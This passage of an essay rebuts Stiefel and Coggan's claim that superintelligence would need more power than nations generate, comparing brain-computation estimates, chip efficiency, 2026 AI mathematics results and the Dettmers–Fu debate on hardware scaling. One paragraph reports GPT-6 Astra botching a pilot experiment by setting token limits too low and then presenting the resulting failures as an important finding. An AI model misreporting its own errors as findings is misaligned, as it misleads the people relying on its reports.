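What the project simulated matters far more. The scaled-up computer would run at 1.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and eight hours at that rate comes to 4 × 10²³ operations for one second of thought. Carlsmith's middle estimate of what a brain's work requires was 10¹⁵, which is 400 million times lower. He gave less than a 10 percent chance that the answer was above 10²¹. (The supercomputer probably did fewer operations than its rating, so 4 × 10²³ may be somewhat high.)

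The extra operations simulate the biology of cells. Stiefel and Coggan call their ratio a lower bound because the simulation leaves out much of that biology, including gene regulation, most of the chemistry inside cells and the support cells called glia. They also point out that some of the brain's 12 watts goes to upkeep, so it uses less than that for computing. All of this would matter if a mind needed a copy of every process in a neuron. If it doesn't, adding detail to the simulation makes the estimate of the energy a mind needs less accurate.

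The problem with this comparison is that each kind of hardware is very inefficient at imitating the other's parts. If we instead judge both by long multiplication, as in the earlier example, the brain is about 2 × 10¹⁶ times less efficient than a Rubin, a larger factor than the one Stiefel and Coggan found in the brain's favour.

### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate the objection that a machine needn't copy neurons. They agree, but argue that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out" by whatever replaces them, just as a car and an ox must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance.

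The analogy is a good one, because friction determines how much work it takes to pull the cart, whatever pulls it. But the way to estimate how much fuel the car would burn is to measure that work. Stiefel and Coggan in effect simulated the ox's muscles in molecular detail and counted the energy used by the simulation as the car's fuel.

Thinking also has no known equivalent of the cart's friction, since we know of no minimum amount of computation that every method must do. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. A good method makes roughly 10,000 comparisons. In an hour, a person's brain performs nearly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, by Carlsmith's middle estimate, and uses 72,000 joules. A 100-watt computer that sorts the list in 100 microseconds uses a hundredth of a joule.

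Sandberg attributes the difference to the level at which each system does the task. People sort by reading, remembering and comparing, and each step takes about a second and involves a vast number of neurons. The computer works directly on a compact representation of the list. He thinks someone could connect neurons into a fast sorting circuit, but people can't access their own neurons in that way when they think.

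Sorting is the kind of job that computers were made for, and Stiefel and Coggan do not accept success in "limited domains", such as chess or finding a way through a maze, as evidence of human-like intelligence. They argue that clever programs are not robust, flexible or adaptable, that real intelligence comes only from a device about as complex as a brain, and that the simplified neurons used in artificial networks "will certainly not suffice".

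It is fair to ask for more than sorting, but they offer no evidence for their claim about general intelligence, and they state it in a way that is hard to test. A machine that did everything a person does with a thousandth of the computation would seem to refute them, but they could say that it had used a shortcut and so wasn't truly intelligent. Modern language models also don't fit the description of a clever program. Their abilities come from training that takes 10²⁵ operations or more, and programmers code very few of those abilities directly.

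Stiefel and Coggan allow that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of a thousand, but they say this would reduce the problem without solving it. In their optimistic case, however, that saving cuts the power needed from 970 terawatts to 0.97, slightly below the American generating capacity of 1.2 terawatts. Correcting the division lowers the figure to 230 gigawatts, about a fifth of that capacity. Such a machine would be extremely expensive, but its power requirement contradicts their claim that any reasonable assumptions lead to orders of magnitude more power than a large industrial country has.

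### A rival to eight billion people

Stiefel and Coggan include the group-size term because people achieve far more together than alone. They think a superintelligence should have to outdo the whole species, since science and technology are collective work. They concede that ten people don't produce ten times the output of one, and use the full population as a rough approximation.

However, the world's eight billion brains mostly work separately. They keep their own bodies alive and safe, and each learns much of the same language and arithmetic as many others. To overtake human science, a machine would have to outperform the world's researchers, perhaps ten million people.

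The chimpanzee comparison is also hard to reconcile with the group-size term. If a brain three times larger is enough to separate people from chimpanzees, then a modest increase in the size of one mind can achieve what no number of smaller minds could. By that reasoning, a brain three times the size of a human's might already be superintelligent, and there would be no need to multiply by eight billion.

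Neither term could make superintelligence impossible by itself. A human brain uses 12 watts, so an equally efficient machine that did three times as much thinking as all 8 billion people combined would draw 288 gigawatts, or 8 percent of the world's electricity.

### The equation with a 2026 chip

The table shows the equation's results for other values of inefficiency, with superiority still set at 3. The last four rows use Carlsmith's estimates for the brain and a Rubin at a fifth of its rated efficiency.

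| Assumption | Inefficiency | To outdo one person | To outdo everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 970 TW | 7.8 × 10¹² TW |
| Division corrected | 6.5 × 10¹² | 230 TW | 1.9 × 10¹² TW |
| Corrected, with the thousandfold saving | 6.5 × 10⁹ | 230 GW | 1.9 × 10⁹ TW |
| Brain at 10²¹ FLOP/s | 5.5 × 10⁷ | 2 GW | 1.6 × 10⁷ TW |
| Brain at 10¹⁷ | 5,500 | 200 kW | 1,600 TW |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ | 55 | 2 kW | 16 TW |
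| Brain at 10¹³ | 0.55 | 20 W | 160 GW |

At the middle estimate, a machine that outperforms one person would need 2 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. The published figure is 500 billion times higher, entirely because of the inefficiency term. Even at 10²¹ FLOP/s, the machine would need only the output of two large nuclear reactors. The optimistic case is impossible only if a mind requires a simulation of cell biology.

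Whether the world generates enough electricity for a superintelligence depends on how many people it must outdo. At the middle estimate, outdoing everyone at once would take 16 terawatts, more than four times the electricity that the world generates. Outdoing ten million researchers would take about 20 gigawatts, close to the 18 gigawatts that AI-focused data centres averaged in 2025.

These figures cover arithmetic only. At a superiority of 3, the power for a single machine would rise to between 1.5 and 15 megawatts, that of a small data centre, if it had enough Rubins to hold a brain's worth of connection strengths, unless many copies shared the same memory.

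The equation also omits training, but including it wouldn't change the conclusion much. A training run that used a thousand times as much energy as Llama 3's would consume only about 0.1 percent of the world's annual electricity. The larger uncertainty is software, since the table assumes that someone knows how to write a program that turns 10¹⁵ operations a second into human-level thought.

### What AI did in 2026

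In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. Even if the full $1,000 went on electricity, it would buy no more than 10,000 kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each.

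That upper limit leaves out the failed attempts. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so if each unsuccessful attempt took as much computing as a successful one, the limit rises to some 110,000 kilowatt-hours per result. Stiefel and Coggan's optimistic machine would use nearly 3 × 10¹² kilowatt-hours in three hours, 26 million times as much. Some results took more computing than the average. One of the most striking, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it needed much more than three hours.

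The results are also relevant to group size. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that almost all of them came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt.

By December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) described AI as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. Dozens had been solved within a few months, some by AI alone and others by people with heavy AI assistance. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

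Stiefel and Coggan could reply that mathematics is a limited domain. In 2023 they granted that chess programs had arguably reached superhuman intelligence at chess, but they called the game highly formalised and unlike the real world. Mathematics is also formalised, and proofs are unusually easy to check. Still, its hardest open problems were long a standard example of work that takes the best human minds years, and machines now solve them using the power of an ordinary data centre.

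Results are more mixed on work that is harder to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks its own staff do, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes mistakes from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite being shown many examples of Epoch's house style.

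These are failures of judgement, and it isn't obvious that a bigger power supply would fix them. Extra attempts might help with some, but three attempts would use only three times the energy of one, and the equation is wrong by a factor of many millions.

Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, which excludes physical work and most whole jobs. Fable 5.2 is not the superintelligence that Stiefel and Coggan had in mind, but it shows how far AI can get without the power they thought it would need even to match one person.

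### Dettmers on the end of hardware gains

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods of running AI models on low-precision numbers, also argues from physics, but in a different way. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) is about how fast AI's resource needs are growing, not how much power one mind would use.

He starts with the problem of moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they do much less to make moving numbers to it more efficient, so memory now fills most of a chip's area. He writes that a manufacturer could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of arithmetic on one chip, but no memory could supply data fast enough to keep up.

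Dettmers next argues that linear progress needs exponential resources, a rule he thinks holds in every field. If each equal step of improvement takes ten times as much computing as the last, three steps take a thousand times as much. For years GPUs also improved exponentially, which offset this growth and let developers advance at a roughly steady cost. Dettmers thinks GPU performance for the money peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory, circuits for matrix multiplication, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expected only one or two more years of scaling, because those features were used up and improvements to whole racks of chips would run out in 2026 or 2027.

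He applies the same rule to superintelligence, arguing that an AI that tried to improve itself would face the same rising need for resources as its human designers. It could fill gaps in its abilities but couldn't set off a runaway process. He adds that real AGI would also have to do physical work, and that data for training robots is expensive.

Dettmers thinks AI is useful. A month after publishing *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he urged people to have agents write more than 90 percent of their code and text, and disclosed that an AI model had written over 95 percent of that piece from his dictation.

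Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, answered with an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to his employer's summary, *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs use only about 20 percent of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and models answering users often use less than 10 percent. Fu expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to recover much of this. He also points out that the models available in late 2025 had been trained on older hardware, and did not yet show what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs could do.

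The two men debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), and their positions are closer than the titles suggest. Raising a chip's use from 20 percent to 100 percent would be a fivefold gain, and from 5 percent a twentyfold one. These gains are large, but developers can make them only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list. Some arithmetic units are idle for the reason Dettmers gives, that memory can't deliver numbers fast enough. An idle unit also draws less power than a busy one, so using the chip fully would save less energy than time.

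A year on, Dettmers is partly right about the hardware. Rubin does about 1.7 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the B200 of 2024, if reports of its power draw are correct. Without a further cut in precision to help, that is slow progress by historical standards, but it isn't a standstill. (His own claim is about performance for the money, which these figures don't settle.)

His predictions about what the hardware would produce have been less accurate. He suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau in AI, but AI's advances in mathematics in 2026 came after that. His forecast of one or two more years of scaling could still come true, since it covers the period to the end of 2027.

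The rule that linear progress takes exponentially more resources is hard to apply because it depends on the units used to measure progress. A model that goes from nearly proving a theorem to proving it has improved only slightly on most scales, yet only the version that proves it is of much use to a mathematician. The rule also describes the resources needed with a given method. Dettmers himself warns the big laboratories that small companies such as Moonshot have come close to them with far less hardware, so better methods can replace some of the exponential increase in resources.

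He brings up energy only in an analogy. He thinks human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to supply two larger brains, and he thinks computers are approaching a similar limit. Even if he is right about the biology, a data centre's energy supply isn't limited by digestion.

### The case for brain-like hardware

Krauss expected thinking computers to need an architecture very different from today's. Stiefel and Coggan go further and speculate that only something very close to biology will work. They suggest large organic molecules arranged at several scales, or organoids (small clumps of brain cells grown in a laboratory). They would like researchers to identify a "bioflop", the brain's own unit of computation, which they expect to be continuous instead of digital.

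They consider and reject two alternatives, quantum computers and optical links. The quantum computer they discuss had only 2,000 quantum bits and filled a small room. They object that optical links would improve the movement of data but not the computation itself. Yet an optical link might send data for 0.3 picojoules a bit, while a fetch from main memory takes about 5 picojoules a bit, so optical links could save a good deal of energy. Some of the energy of a fetch goes on reading the memory, however, and an optical link wouldn't reduce that part.

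The brain stores connection strengths where it uses them and spends little energy on inactive synapses. Chips could benefit from doing the same, and engineers can build both features in silicon, without living cells or organic molecules.

The argument that only brain-like hardware will work depends on a figure of 2.7 × 10¹³ for the inefficiency of simulating cells on a supercomputer. Brain-like hardware would be better at this, but ordinary chips already recognise speech and prove theorems with far less power than that figure implies.

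Living tissue would also be as slow as the brain. A mind made of organoids might run on 20 watts, but it could not think a thousand times faster than a person. An electronic version of the same layout could run faster but would use more power.
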